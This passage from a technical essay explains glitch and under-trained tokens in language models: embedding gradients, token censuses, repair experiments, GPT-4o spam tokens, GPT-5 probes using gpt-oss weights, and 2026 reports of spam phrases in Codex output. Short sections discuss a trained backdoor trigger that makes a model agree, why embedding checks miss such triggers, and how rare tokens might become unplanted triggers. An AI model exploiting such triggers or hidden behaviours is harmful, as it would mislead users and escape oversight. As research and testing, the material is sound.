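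The model may simply have treated the token as another word. When Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta "So what's the deal with" the token, the answers often read as if he had asked about "tyrant", "antagonist", "entitlement" or "neoliberalism". If the model took " petertodd" to mean something like "antagonist", that one error could explain why it answered his character questions with villains such as Satan, Sauron and The Master. ChatGPT similarly took " SolidGoldMagikarp" to be "distribute". This explanation also fits the behavior of text-davinci-003, which replaced the token with " Leilan" and then wrote cheerful verse about a goddess.

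The substituted words were not always sinister. When the question was changed to "What can you tell me about the string", they included "nanometre", "neutrino", "midnight" and "minutemen", and Watkins saw no theme beyond a preference for words starting with "n". Substitution also doesn't explain why "antagonist" was a candidate. The few appearances of the token in training may have placed it near such words, or the token may have ended up there by accident.

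Confusion with a similar-looking name is unlikely to explain the effect on the AI theme, because "petertogg" looks just as similar and did not have the same effect. Another near miss occurred by chance in February 2023, when ChatGPT started writing harmless verse in praise of the Bitcoin developer. By then its tokenizer probably split the name into "pet", "erto" and "dd". Watkins now thinks OpenAI replaced the model at the same time, so the new split may not be the only cause of the change.

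### Loaded prompts and selected outputs

Some of the most disturbing texts came from prompts that already contained strange or dark language. One included two sentences that davinci had written earlier, one of which described " petertodd" as "a self-modifying loop". Another set up a simulated interview and described its subject as having elements of a dark wizard and a terrifying monster, and Watkins concedes that the result was not very surprising. But a plain request for a poem contains nothing dark, and the animal-story prompts produced kind stories when the name was " Leilan".

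The character questions are an intermediate case. A famous villain is an obvious answer to a question about Star Wars or Doctor Who, and the model might name one when asked about many unfamiliar names. But text-davinci-003 seldom chose villains when Watkins asked it similar questions, so at least in that model the format alone was not enough to produce them.

Selection probably explains how " petertodd" came to attention, since a few of the thousands of outputs that Rumbelow and Watkins had collected were likely to look meaningful. Selection cannot explain the later counts, which came from new completions, but it does affect the memorable quotations. Watkins found in late 2023 that davinci-instruct-beta no longer produced the sentence about the world of madness. When he supplied the text up to "world of ma", K, N, D and G were almost equally probable as the next letter, so "madness" was only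 one of several likely endings. Another run ended in "manipulation". The opening "Nothing is fair" was more stable and still appeared in about half of the runs.

The response to a second token changed more drastically. In early 2023 the same model had answered "?????-?????-" with an insult every time. By December it gave the insult in about 3% of runs and repeated the string correctly in the rest. Watkins suspects that OpenAI had trained the model further. If so, a fairly small change was enough to mostly remove a response that had seemed fixed.

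### The open models

*Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J* describes the closest attempt at a replication. Three open models (GPT2-small, GPT2-xl and GPT-J) each completed three prompts 250 times, and three chatbots then summarized the completions. The chatbots mostly described " Leilan" as feminine, spiritual and connected with ancient Mesopotamia. They described " petertodd" mainly as a ruler or another male authority, and often as a capable engineer or manager in GPT-J's completions. They only sometimes described him as a villain, most often in GPT2-xl's completions.

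The " Leilan" theme thus carried over fairly well and the hostile one only weakly. Even this is uncertain, because the prompts described the names as archetypes, and one included the question of what the two represented "respectively", which invites a contrast. A separate request for lists of associated words brought out more of the hostile associations and some related to Bitcoin. The post gives no counts of these themes and includes no ordinary names or other glitch tokens for comparison. There is therefore still no controlled replication in an open model, although anyone could put Watkins's character questions to GPT-J with a dozen other names.

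### A theme is not yet a disposition

The AI comparisons are the best evidence that a single glitch token can shift a model's output towards coherent content, and that a slightly different spelling does not. Ordinary words also shift output, which makes the effect less remarkable. A story about Sauron, for example, will also be dark. But a reader who sees " petertodd" has no way to predict the theme, because the model's associations with the token do not match the string's meaning for people.

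A hidden disposition would have to affect more than what a model writes about. In nearly all of Watkins's prompts, " petertodd" was the topic, so the results provide little information about whether GPT-3 would have treated a user differently if the token had merely appeared in a request to correct some code. A backdoor trained into a model can change its behaviour on tasks unrelated to the trigger, but Watkins reports no test of this kind for " petertodd".

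## Under-trained tokens in open-weight models

OpenAI never released GPT-3's embeddings, so Rumbelow and Watkins could not check whether training had missed the tokens that caused its strange outputs. Many other developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can look up a token's embedding in Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. For a few models, the training text is also public.

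As with GPT-2, the standard explanation is that developers build the tokenizer on one collection of text and train the model on another. A token stays in the vocabulary even if it hardly appears in the text used for training.

Some models share a vocabulary, so comparing them gives a rough test of this explanation. EleutherAI built GPT-NeoX 20B's tokenizer on The Pile, the same dataset it used to train the model, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in that model. OLMo v1.7, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has 178. Models that use GPT-2's vocabulary show a similar pattern, with 67 under-trained tokens in GPT-2 XL, 103 in Microsoft's Phi-2 and 200 in GPT-J. Land and Bartolo think the training data of Phi-2 and GPT-J differs more from the text used to build the tokenizer. They confirmed " SolidGoldMagikarp"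 as under-trained in both models but not in GPT-2, so a vocabulary alone does not determine which tokens are under-trained.

Byte-pair encoding counts total occurrences, so a string that is rare on the internet can still get a vocabulary entry if one file repeats it often enough. The tokenizer training data for the code model StarCoder2 is public, and Land and Bartolo used it to trace several odd tokens to single documents. One illustrates the maximum length of Java variable names by repeating "Lorem ipsum" text without spaces. Another lists solutions to a Wordle game by dialect, which explains the Swiss German tokens. According to *From Where Words Come* (2026), variable names and their parts make up 44% of the under-trained tokens in StarCoder2 3B. In two code models with larger vocabularies, most under-trained tokens are non-Latin words or characters.

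### What happens to a token that never occurs

Besides the input table, from which a language model reads the embedding $e_v$ of a token $v$, it has an output table. This contains a second list of numbers, $u_v$, which the model uses to score $v$ as a possible next token. If $h_t$ is the model's final internal state at position $t$, the probability of $v$ is

$$p_t(v)=\frac{\exp(u_v\cdot h_t)}{\sum_w \exp(u_w\cdot h_t)}.$$

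Training reduces the loss $L=-\sum_t \log p_t(x_{t+1})$, which is large when the model gives the actual next token $x_{t+1}$ a low probability. Each training step moves every number in the model slightly against its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that number. Land and Bartolo explain in words how this affects an absent token, and computing the derivatives makes their argument exact.

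For the input table, let $a_t$ be the embedding that enters the model at position $t$. Token $v$ enters only where it occurs, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_v}=\sum_{t:\,x_t=v}\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_t}.$$

If $v$ never occurs, the sum has no terms and the gradient is exactly zero. The embedding can then change only through weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights a little at each step. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay strength $\lambda$, both constant, the embedding after $n$ steps is

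$$e_v^{(n)}=(1-\eta\lambda)^n\,e_v^{(0)}.$$

For example, with $\eta=0.0003$ and $\lambda=0.1$, 100,000 steps shrink the embedding to about 5% of its original length. Without weight decay, the embedding keeps its random starting values, which are typically small.

The output table is different, because the model scores every token at every position:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_v}=\sum_t\big(p_t(v)-\mathbf{1}[x_{t+1}=v]\big)\,h_t.$$

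The indicator $\mathbf{1}[x_{t+1}=v]$ equals 1 when $v$ is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. When it is 1, the training update moves $u_v$ towards $h_t$. At every other position, the update moves $u_v$ away from $h_t$, in proportion to the probability the model gave to $v$. If $v$ never occurs in the training data, every update moves $u_v$ away, by less as the probability of $v$ approaches zero. These updates are similar for all absent tokens, so their output embeddings end up pointing in similar directions.

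Training therefore teaches the model not to write an absent token, but nothing about how to read it.

Some models save memory by using the same embedding table for input and output. With these tied embeddings, $e_v$ and $u_v$ are the same vector, and its gradient is the sum of the two expressions above. For an absent token, the input part is still zero but the output part is not. Training therefore moves the token's input embedding from its starting values, but only because the model is learning not to output the token. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so Rumbelow and Watkins's suggestion that training hardly changed these embeddings is probably not quite right for that model. The shared push may also be why they found GPT2-xl's glitch tokens so far from the centroid.

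### The census of 2024

Land and Bartolo used this reasoning to conduct the first systematic census of under-trained tokens, covering 24 models. Li and colleagues had published their sweep a month earlier, but they counted the tokens on which a model failed a task, whether or not under-training was the cause.

For models with separate input and output embedding tables, Land and Bartolo mainly use the length of the input embedding, which should be unusually short for a token the model never saw in training. How well this works depends on how the developer applied weight decay. OLMo v1.7 applies it to all embeddings, so those of unseen tokens are close to zero. GPT-NeoX applies it only to the weights used in a given step, so its unseen tokens have embeddings that are short but not close to zero. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, so input embedding length is not a reliable guide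 for that model.

For tied embeddings, they need examples of tokens that training certainly missed. Developers often reserve placeholder entries for later use, and some vocabularies contain byte values that never occur in valid text. Land and Bartolo average the output embeddings of such tokens to get a reference direction $u_{\text{ref}}$, and measure every other token's distance from it:

$$C_v = 1-\frac{u_v\cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\|u_v\|\,\|u_{\text{ref}}\|}.$$

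A small $C_v$ means that the token's vector points in nearly the same direction as those of the known unused tokens. *MUTANT* (2025), which presents a tokenizer for several languages, created a cleaner reference by adding dummy tokens that never occurred in the training data.

A large component shared by all the embeddings in a table could hide the direction that matters. Such a component can build up without affecting the output, because adding the same vector $c$ to every output embedding changes every score by the same amount, $c\cdot h_t$, and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Land and Bartolo noticed that Gemma's embeddings resemble each other. They tried subtracting the average embedding and, separately, removing the direction along which the embeddings vary most. In Gemma 2B, subtracting the average raised the number of confirmed tokens from 3,161 to 3,310, while removing the direction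 lowered it to 2,889. Neither correction gave a consistent gain in other models, so they kept the simpler measure.

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, looked for groups of tokens with similar output embeddings. The tightest group in Gemma-2-2B consists of words with the long "s" of old printed books, and Miyashita infers that Google trained the model on a large amount of such text. The tightest groups in Qwen2.5 consist of Korean characters. The groups in both models may be tight because the training text lacked these strings, since the output embeddings of absent tokens share a direction. Land and Bartolo had found tokens with the long "s" among the under-trained ones in the first Gemma models, and Korean characters that never appear in normal text among Qwen's under-trained tokens, although the two studies examined different versions of the models.

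Land and Bartolo tested the 2% of entries with the most suspicious values, because an unusual embedding does not prove that a token causes trouble. They used three prompts that make an ordinary token very easy to predict. The first contains many completed examples of a device that repeats its input exactly. The second is a question about what a string means, preceded by an example whose answer begins by quoting the string. The third is the token repeated several times. The model continues each prompt for three tokens, and the candidate counts as confirmed if its probability stays below 1% at every step of all three continuations.

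These are the results for ten of the models:

| Model | Tied embeddings | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Confirmed share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | yes | 50,257 | 999 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | no | 50,400 | 999 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | no | 50,277 | 993 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | no | 50,280 | 993 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 2 7B | no | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
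| Llama 3 8B | no | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | no | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.62% |
| Command R+ | yes | 255,029 | 5,012 | 75 | 0.03% |
| Gemma 2B | yes | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
| Gemma 7B | yes | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |

The 2% cut-off misses few under-trained tokens in OLMo. When Land and Bartolo tested nearly the whole vocabulary, they confirmed 191, only slightly more than among the top candidates alone. The cut-off probably misses more in Qwen, where 83% of the tested tokens failed.

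Large vocabularies tend to contain more under-trained tokens, but the smaller Gemma model has four times as many confirmed tokens as the larger one, even though they share a vocabulary. Similarly, Command R has 306 confirmed tokens, while the larger Command R+ has 75. The larger models may have trained on more text, or they may learn more from a few occurrences. Llama 2 is an exception, with more confirmed tokens at 70 billion parameters (32) than at 7 billion.

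The test depends on what the model writes, so it can flag a token that the model reads normally. AI21's Jamba model has a control token that marks the start of a text. The token's embedding shows that it occurred in training, but the model never has to predict it, and its probability in the test peaked at about $10^{-8}$. The test can also miss a harmful token, because repeating a token many times makes it easier to copy than in an ordinary conversation.

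The count depends heavily on the criterion. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, gave the chat version of Llama 2 7B one attempt to repeat each token and counted every inexact answer as a failure. They found 6,425 glitch tokens in the same vocabulary where Land and Bartolo confirmed 20. Similarly loose criteria also give counts in the thousands for newer models, and Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, report up to 48,287 in one model. Most of these tokens are probably not under-trained in Land and Bartolo's sense.

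Open models also helped Land and Bartolo find glitch tokens in closed ones. Several open models use or extend the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so their under-trained tokens were good candidates for glitch tokens in those closed models. Land and Bartolo put these tokens into a list of "passwords" and asked the closed models to rearrange the list without changing any value. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed to handle many of the tokens correctly. Glitch tokens in GPT-5 were later found the same way, using OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models.

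### Unreachable tokens, special tokens and fragments

A token can be absent from training for reasons other than a difference between two collections of text. Configuration errors make some tokens unreachable, meaning that the tokenizer never outputs them. The developers of Command R manually added over 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens, and the embeddings show that none of them were trained. But a token that is unreachable today may still have occurred in training. OLMo's tokenizer has more than 200 unreachable combinations of spaces and line breaks, and many of them appear in its training statistics. Land and Bartolo traced this partly to a change in the tokenizer software.

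Special tokens are entries that developers define by hand, for instance to mark the beginning of a text. Many are only held in reserve, including 1,542 untrained ones in Jamba. Others appeared in the training text by accident, probably because programming guides and code repositories mention them. Land and Bartolo mostly omit the reserved tokens from their discussion because developers usually leave them unused on purpose. They also exclude tokens that contain only part of a character's bytes, which *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (2024) examines in pairs.

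Fragments left over from byte-pair merges are the most interesting group, because they can be absent from the tokenized training data even when the model trains on exactly the text that produced its tokenizer. In Qwen's vocabulary, the four-character Chinese idiom 莫名其妙 ("confusing") is token 115135, and its first three characters, which mean nothing alone, are token 115134. The idiom may occur thousands of times in the training text, but the tokenizer always turns it into the longer token, so the fragment's embedding is never trained.

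The adjacent numbers are typical. If a new token occurs almost only inside one longer string, the pair that completes the string is nearly as frequent as the token itself, so the procedure soon merges that pair too and the two tokens get nearby numbers. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* proposes using these small gaps between token numbers to find suspicious tokens from the vocabulary alone. " TheNitrome" (42089) and " TheNitromeFan" (42090) fit the pattern.

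Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, measured how common fragments are. They let $F_1$ be the number of times that a token appears in the finished tokenization of a large English web collection, and $F_2$ the number of times that longer tokens absorb it. The ratio

$$R=\frac{F_1}{F_1+F_2}$$

is low for a token that mostly disappears into longer ones. That alone would also catch useful parts of words such as "re", so they added a condition. The neighbours of a true fragment must be predictable on at least one side, as " includ" is nearly always followed by one of a few endings. By this definition, fragments make up between 4% and 10% of the Latin-script tokens in six widely used tokenizers.

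### Rare tokens that do little harm, and frequent ones that do

Thousands of fragments are rare, but rarity alone does not seem to make them triggers. Sun and colleagues tested this by introducing small errors into 10,000 questions so that a fragment appeared. Misspelling "assembly" as "asssembly", for example, turns one common token into "ass" and "sembly". The models still answered most questions correctly, though the errors lowered the score of Qwen-3-8B by 1.78 points out of about 80, and that of the larger Qwen-3-32B by 0.98 points. Splitting the fragments into better-known pieces reduced these losses to 0.82 and 0.29 points, so the fragments caused part of the damage.

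This result is consistent with the gradient argument. The ratio $R$ is relative, and the web collection contains about 171 billion tokens, so a fragment with a very low ratio can still occur many times. The model also doesn't have to reproduce the fragment to answer a question, and the rest of the sentence usually makes the meaning clear.

Typing errors are one of the main ways fragments get into training data at all. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* reports only 13 occurrences of " practition" in OpenWebText, the open recreation of GPT-2's training data. Most came from misspellings such as "practitionerr", unusual forms such as "practitioning", or stray line breaks. The fragment "ortunately", with 14 occurrences, behaved like a glitch token in GPT-2, while " volunte", with 34, did not. These counts would fit a threshold of a few dozen occurrences, though three tokens are far too few to establish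 one. Because a typo in an ordinary word can produce a fragment, the fragment can have a larger basin than its odd spelling suggests.

Many glitch tokens may have been in the training text, which is the stronger challenge to the standard explanation. *SolidGoldMagikarp III* includes the suggestion that developers removed the relevant web pages before training. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* considers this unlikely for most of the tokens and reports sources for almost all of them in OpenWebText. Neel Nanda counted only 99 GPT-2 tokens that never occur in that dataset, so at least 42 of the 141 tokens on the list of weird tokens must occur in it.

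A token that occurred only once or twice would still be under-trained. The longest token in the "ÃÂ" series is harder for the standard explanation to account for, because it occurs 9,468 times in OpenWebText. Every instance comes from archive.org, where one page contains a run of about 200,000 characters. GPT-3 failed on every length of this string that Watkins and Rumbelow tried. The token's gradient is certainly not zero, but nearly all of it comes from the same context, from which the model can learn to continue a run of "ÃÂ" and probably little else. Variety of context may therefore matter as well as frequency. The evidence is indirect, since OpenAI's training data could differ from OpenWebText, especially for pages this repetitive.

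### What happens after the embedding

The gradient argument explains why an embedding is abnormal, but not how the abnormality leads to a wrong answer. To find out how, Zhang and colleagues recorded what happens inside Llama 2 when it is asked to repeat a token. They compared the 6,425 tokens the model had failed on with an equal number of randomly chosen normal ones.

Each of Llama 2's 32 layers has two main components. Attention combines information from different positions in the text, using weights between 0 and 1 that determine how much each earlier position contributes. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Zhang and colleagues found that the attention weights for normal tokens were mostly low and smoothly distributed, while those for glitch tokens were distributed irregularly. When they reduced the MLP values to two dimensions,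 the normal tokens formed a dense cluster and the glitch tokens were widely scattered.

Two other models showed similar differences. In Qwen-7B-Chat, attention weights were mostly below 0.2 for normal tokens and mostly between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, typical values were about 0.5 for normal tokens and 0.7 for glitch tokens.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how far apart the two groups were at each layer of Llama 2. The distance was greatest in layers 19 to 31, close to the output, and they conclude that the network amplifies a small initial disturbance. This is plausible, but the size of internal values can change from layer to layer for ordinary text too. Comparing two groups of normal tokens would show how much of the increase is specific to glitch tokens. The groups also overlap. A classifier that used only these internal measurements had F1 scores between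 0.42 and 0.61 in five models. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

Their repair experiment provides better evidence about causes. They identified MLP neurons that are active for over 99% of normal tokens and others that are inactive for all of them. While the model processed a glitch token, they raised the values of the first set and reduced those of the second in layers 19 to 28. Llama 2 then correctly repeated 63% of the tokens it had failed on, and the average over five models was 50%. The correction was the same for every token, so it contained no information about any token's spelling. The model must already have had the information needed to repeat the repaired tokens, and something in the later layers had prevented its use. That could hardly be true of a token whose embedding was never trained, so the repaired tokens are probably among the milder cases that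 a loose criterion includes.

When Tang and colleagues applied this repair to ten other models, it fixed only 25% of glitch tokens on average. Their criterion was stricter, because a repaired token had to pass tests of spelling and length as well as repetition. They also tested a method that changes only the token's embedding, by mixing it with the embeddings of nearby normal tokens. This fixed 58% of glitch tokens on average, so for more than half of them, a different embedding was enough for the rest of the network to work correctly.

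### Triggers that training taught and triggers it missed

A glitch token and a planted phrase can have similar visible effects, but a backdoor is narrow because the model learned an exception during training. Khilar's training rewarded agreement on examples that contained "Quartz ledger:" and correction on those that did not, which pushed the model to distinguish the two cases.

An under-trained token is a narrow trigger because training never shaped its embedding. No training example taught the model to give the strange answer or to distinguish the token from similar strings. Those strings work normally because the tokenizer builds them from other tokens, whose embeddings were trained.

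The trigger "Quartz ledger:" consists of common tokens with ordinary embeddings, so Land and Bartolo's measurements would not reveal the backdoor. Training also gave the model a specific response to that trigger, but none to tokens absent from the training data. If weight decay has brought the embeddings of several absent tokens close to zero, the model may be unable to tell them apart. In one of Land and Bartolo's tests, a closed model's output described the second and third passwords in a list as identical to the first, although all three were different.

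A model's failure to repeat an under-trained token is partly learned. During training, the output side of the model learned to give a very low probability to all tokens that are never the right answer, without anyone having to single one out. This training cannot explain why a model talks about curry when asked about "TheNitrome", because the answer did not require the model to write the token.

Tokens that occur only a few times lie between the two. " petertodd" had evidently occurred often enough for GPT-3 to associate it with Bitcoin. If all the occurrences of a rare token came from one hostile discussion, its few gradient updates would pull the embedding towards that discussion, no other text would correct it, and the model would learn a trigger that nobody had planted.

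## GPT-5 tokens predicted from the weights of gpt-oss

OpenAI built new, larger vocabularies for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and both contained glitch tokens. GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 entries, twice as many as GPT-2's. One of its glitch tokens was " davidjl", from the username of r/counting's top-ranked member. In June 2023, Willison noted that GPT-4 repeated it as "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL". These answers keep some of the right letters, so the model had probably learned a little about the token. *SmartyHeaderCode* describes a search for other glitch tokens among those numbered 98,000 to 99,999, mainly by putting them into requests such as "repeat this string".

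GPT-4o followed in May 2024 with a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, meant to encode languages other than English more compactly. Within days, Tianle Cai published a list of the model's 100 longest Chinese tokens. According to *GPT-4o’s Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites*, a report from MIT Technology Review, only three were everyday phrases. The rest came from gambling and pornography, and the longest means "free Japanese porn video to watch". Spam sites repeat the same phrases on thousands of pages, so these became single tokens.

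Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, had six experts label every token in this vocabulary with more than two Chinese characters. They classified 773 of them, or 46.6%, as polluted, mostly with gambling (459) and adult content (219). They then asked ten OpenAI models, in Chinese, to repeat and to explain both polluted and ordinary tokens. These are the percentages of correct answers for five of the models:

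| Model | Repeats ordinary tokens | Repeats polluted tokens | Explains ordinary tokens | Explains polluted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100.0 | 100.0 | 86.1 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4o | 96.0 | 54.2 | 88.0 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini | 89.6 | 33.1 | 89.0 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 97.1 | 60.3 | 81.8 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.7 | 51.7 | 90.2 | 46.2 |

GPT-4 Turbo is the only one of the ten with the older vocabulary, which splits the spam phrases into smaller tokens. It repeated all of them, so the phrases themselves are not hard to copy. If the behaviour is failure to repeat, $r(T)$ for GPT-4o is about 46% and $r(0)$ is about 4%. The polluted tokens are therefore less reliable triggers than those Rumbelow and Watkins selected for GPT-J, for which $r(T)$ was 80%.

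### Embeddings that are too short or too long

These results came from asking the models. In August 2025, OpenAI made a different approach possible by releasing the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Their tokenizer extends GPT-4o's and has 201,088 entries, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month without its weights, also uses the GPT-4o vocabulary. In September, Lennart Finke published an analysis that used the open weights to look for glitch tokens in GPT-5.

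Finke started with the length of each token's input embedding, which is a list of 2,880 numbers:

$$\|e_v\|=\sqrt{e_{v,1}^2+e_{v,2}^2+\dots+e_{v,2880}^2}.$$

About 936 tokens form a separate group whose embeddings have lengths of around 2. Since weight decay shrinks the embedding of a token that never occurs, Finke concluded that these tokens probably never appeared in the training data of gpt-oss.

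Almost none of these tokens could work as triggers in ordinary use. They are special tokens that OpenAI holds in reserve, some single bytes (including eleven values that never occur in valid text), and token 20373, which stands for five bytes that do not form valid text. These may be the last five of the six bytes that encode 澳门, the Chinese name of Macau, which would make the token an ordinary merge fragment. This explanation is simpler than Finke's guess that the bytes combine two characters from different encodings and spell "border gate".

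The longest embeddings, which include those of the spam phrases, are about a hundred times longer than those in the group of 936. The English tokens with the longest embeddings include " accordingly" (246.7), " code" (243.7) and "The" (233.2). Finke suggests that training on reasoning and programming tasks may have lengthened these embeddings. Among tokens with non-Latin characters, the longest include Abkhaz word fragments, Thai football phrases, and Chinese advertising such as "这里只有精品" ("only fine things here", 212.4) and "天天好彩票" ("good lottery every day", 206.6).

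This contradicts the simplest explanation of the spam tokens, which is that OpenAI removed the spam after building the tokenizer and the model never saw these phrases. A token's input embedding cannot grow if the token never appears in training. So if all the embeddings started at a similar length, the tokens with long embeddings must have appeared in training.

It is less clear why a rare token would end up with such a long embedding. One untested possibility is that its few contexts were nearly identical, so its training updates all pointed the same way and added up, whereas those for a common word partly cancel out. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found contexts of this kind on a Chinese news page from the public dataset mC4, which had spam at the beginning and end and contained the name of a lottery game, 大发快三, 67 times. They suspect that such tokens appear only in the first stage of training,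 and only next to other spam. This could explain why models often respond to one spam token with another.

### What GPT-5 did with the candidates

Finke opens with the Abkhaz word for "population", ауааԥсыра, which is a single token. When Finke gave GPT-5 the prompt "Repeat after me:" followed by the word in quotation marks, GPT-5 replied ആളുകൾ, Malayalam for "people". The reply is in the wrong language and script, but its meaning is close. An untrained embedding could hardly produce this, so GPT-5 seems to have learned roughly what the token means without learning how to write it.

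GPT-5 also gave a partly correct answer when asked the meaning of 毛片免费观看, a phrase advertising free pornographic videos. It identified the phrase as Chinese text about watching something and listed some of its characters, but understated the sexual meaning. Finke takes this as evidence that GPT-5's training text contained the phrase at least once.

For a larger test, Finke selected the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings in gpt-oss. Five models had to translate each token into English and name its language, four times per token. Claude 4, which has a different tokenizer, served as a control and always answered correctly. The published results cover 49 entries, and counting them up gives these totals:

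| Model | 4 of 4 correct | 2 or 3 correct | 1 correct | None correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 18 | 10 | 2 | 19 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4 | 6 | 7 | 32 |
| GPT-5 nano | 8 | 10 | 3 | 28 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12 | 13 | 6 | 18 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 10 | 6 | 7 | 26 |

All three closed models failed completely on many of the tokens, and on eleven entries none of the five models gave a correct answer. Every model answered correctly every time on only two entries, the name of a Chinese military website and a phrase for softcore films. Four attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. One phrase, an invitation code for a lottery site, appears twice in the results, and GPT-5 translated it correctly two or three times in one row and never in the other. The two rows may be different tokens, for example with and without a leading space, or the difference may be chance.

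Finke also tried other odd tokens on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o spelled "CHANTABILITY", the end of "MERCHANTABILITY" in software licences, as "Chanceability". When asked for a poem with "CHKERRQ", a name from C code, GPT-4o mini wrote about the word "terminate". Given 風吹けば名無し, once the default username on a Japanese baseball forum, it made up an explanation that involved baseball. Here too, the model had learned the context in which a token occurred but could not spell it.

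### Why one model's weights can predict another's failures

A tester who can only send prompts to GPT-5 has to find its glitch tokens by trial and error, which for single tokens means up to 200,000 prompts. Finke's 50 Chinese candidates came from a table of weights in gpt-oss, before anyone had prompted GPT-5 with them. Land and Bartolo had used the same approach on earlier OpenAI models. The method works only if the two models share a vocabulary, so that the same text reaches both as the same token, and if their training neglected the same tokens.

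The second condition held only in part. Of the 26 entries on which gpt-oss-120b never succeeded, GPT-5 also failed every time on 15 (58%). Of the other 23, it failed every time on 4 (17%). The failures of gpt-oss-120b therefore helped predict those of GPT-5, but GPT-5 always translated correctly five entries that gpt-oss-120b never did. Possible explanations are that GPT-5 is larger or that its training text contained more of the spam.

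The result is weaker evidence for using embedding length to find glitch tokens than it first appears. The tokens " accordingly" and " code" have longer embeddings than any spam phrase, and nobody reports trouble with them, so length pointed to glitch tokens only after Finke had set the English tokens aside. Someone who reads Chinese could have picked many of the same Chinese candidates from the vocabulary alone, as Cai did in 2024. Finke did not test Chinese tokens with embeddings of ordinary length, so the experiment cannot show how much the measurement added. The Abkhaz word is better evidence for the method because few testers would have thought to try it, but one example doesn't show how often such guesses succeed.

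Commenters objected to treating length as a measure of how often a token occurred in training. One called it a proxy "with many conflated factors" and wanted experiments that varied those factors one at a time. The same commenter pointed out that the argument about absent tokens depends on how OpenAI applied weight decay and on whether the models have tied embeddings, because tied embeddings change even for absent tokens.

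The model card shows that gpt-oss does not tie its input and output embeddings. Two separate tables would contain $2\times201{,}088\times2{,}880\approx1.158$ billion numbers, which matches the 1.16 billion embedding parameters OpenAI reports. The card does not describe the weight decay. However, Finke's main conclusion requires only that decay did not lengthen embeddings and that the spam tokens' embeddings did not start out far longer than those of the reserved tokens, both of which are likely.

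The objection about frequency is stronger, because common English words and obscure lottery advertisements both have long embeddings. Length may show that a token occurred in training, but not how often. Other measurements have the same problem. Miyashita found conspicuous groups of unwanted vocabulary in the output table of Qwen2.5 and attributed them to appearing too often in training, whereas glitch tokens are usually explained by appearing too rarely.

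As an independent check on frequency, Finke counted each token's search results on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The models tended to answer correctly more often for tokens with more results, with a rank correlation of 0.448 (1 would be a perfect match). GitHub is a plausible source of these phrases because it hosts spam pages and lists of words for content filters to block. But as Finke acknowledges, a phrase that is common on GitHub may also be common across the web. The correlation fits the idea that the models fail most on the phrases they have seen least.

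### The same phrases in 2026

In early 2026 the spam tokens began to appear in the output of OpenAI's models, though no user had typed them. In *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reported lottery slogans in messages and files written by OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Another user in the same discussion posted a log from GPT-5.3-Codex dated 20 February. After finishing its answer, the model had tried to run a command, but the command appeared as visible text next to a lottery slogan and the Armenian word for "commentary". In the message format of gpt-oss, "commentary" names the channel for such commands, so the model had apparently replaced the word with its translation, much as GPT-5 did with the Abkhaz word. The user saw the problem only in long conversations, and GPT-5.2-Codex did not show it on the same task.

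In these cases the tokens are part of the model's odd output, and the trigger, if there is one, is the attempt to call a tool after a long context. One report, *Is ChatGPT hacked?*, also contains evidence about the tokens as input. It describes GPT-5.2 printing a series of gambling phrases when it should have called a function. When the user pasted the output into ChatGPT, it treated the Chinese as gibberish, while Google's Gemini translated it easily. The phrases included 东臣, on which all five models had failed in Finke's test. GPT-5.2 stopped printing the phrases when the user removed two settings that restricted tool calls.

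爱范儿's *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, covers the problem into September. OpenAI's support staff wrote on 25 July that they knew about it and expected future model updates to solve it. In August, similar phrases started appearing at the end of the titles ChatGPT gives conversations. These phrases were less frequent by September. The article suggests that the model writing the titles sometimes fails to stop, and then continues with one of the many spam tokens.

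The same article has the most recent test of the tokens as triggers, from October 2026, more than two years after GPT-4o introduced the vocabulary. It invites readers to ask ChatGPT to repeat or explain 给主人留下些什么吧 ("leave something for the owner") or a lottery phrase with a leading space, and reports that the answers are unrelated to the question. 爱范儿 gives no counts and does not identify the model that answered.

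There is even less evidence for GPT-6. Tang and colleagues list it among the models with glitch tokens, but their source is a user's bug report about an endless loop of repeated tokens. None of the ten models they tested is from OpenAI. Nobody appears to have published a test of GPT-6 on individual tokens. If it still uses the GPT-4o vocabulary, repeating Finke's experiment on it would take 200 prompts.

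## The same text split into different tokens

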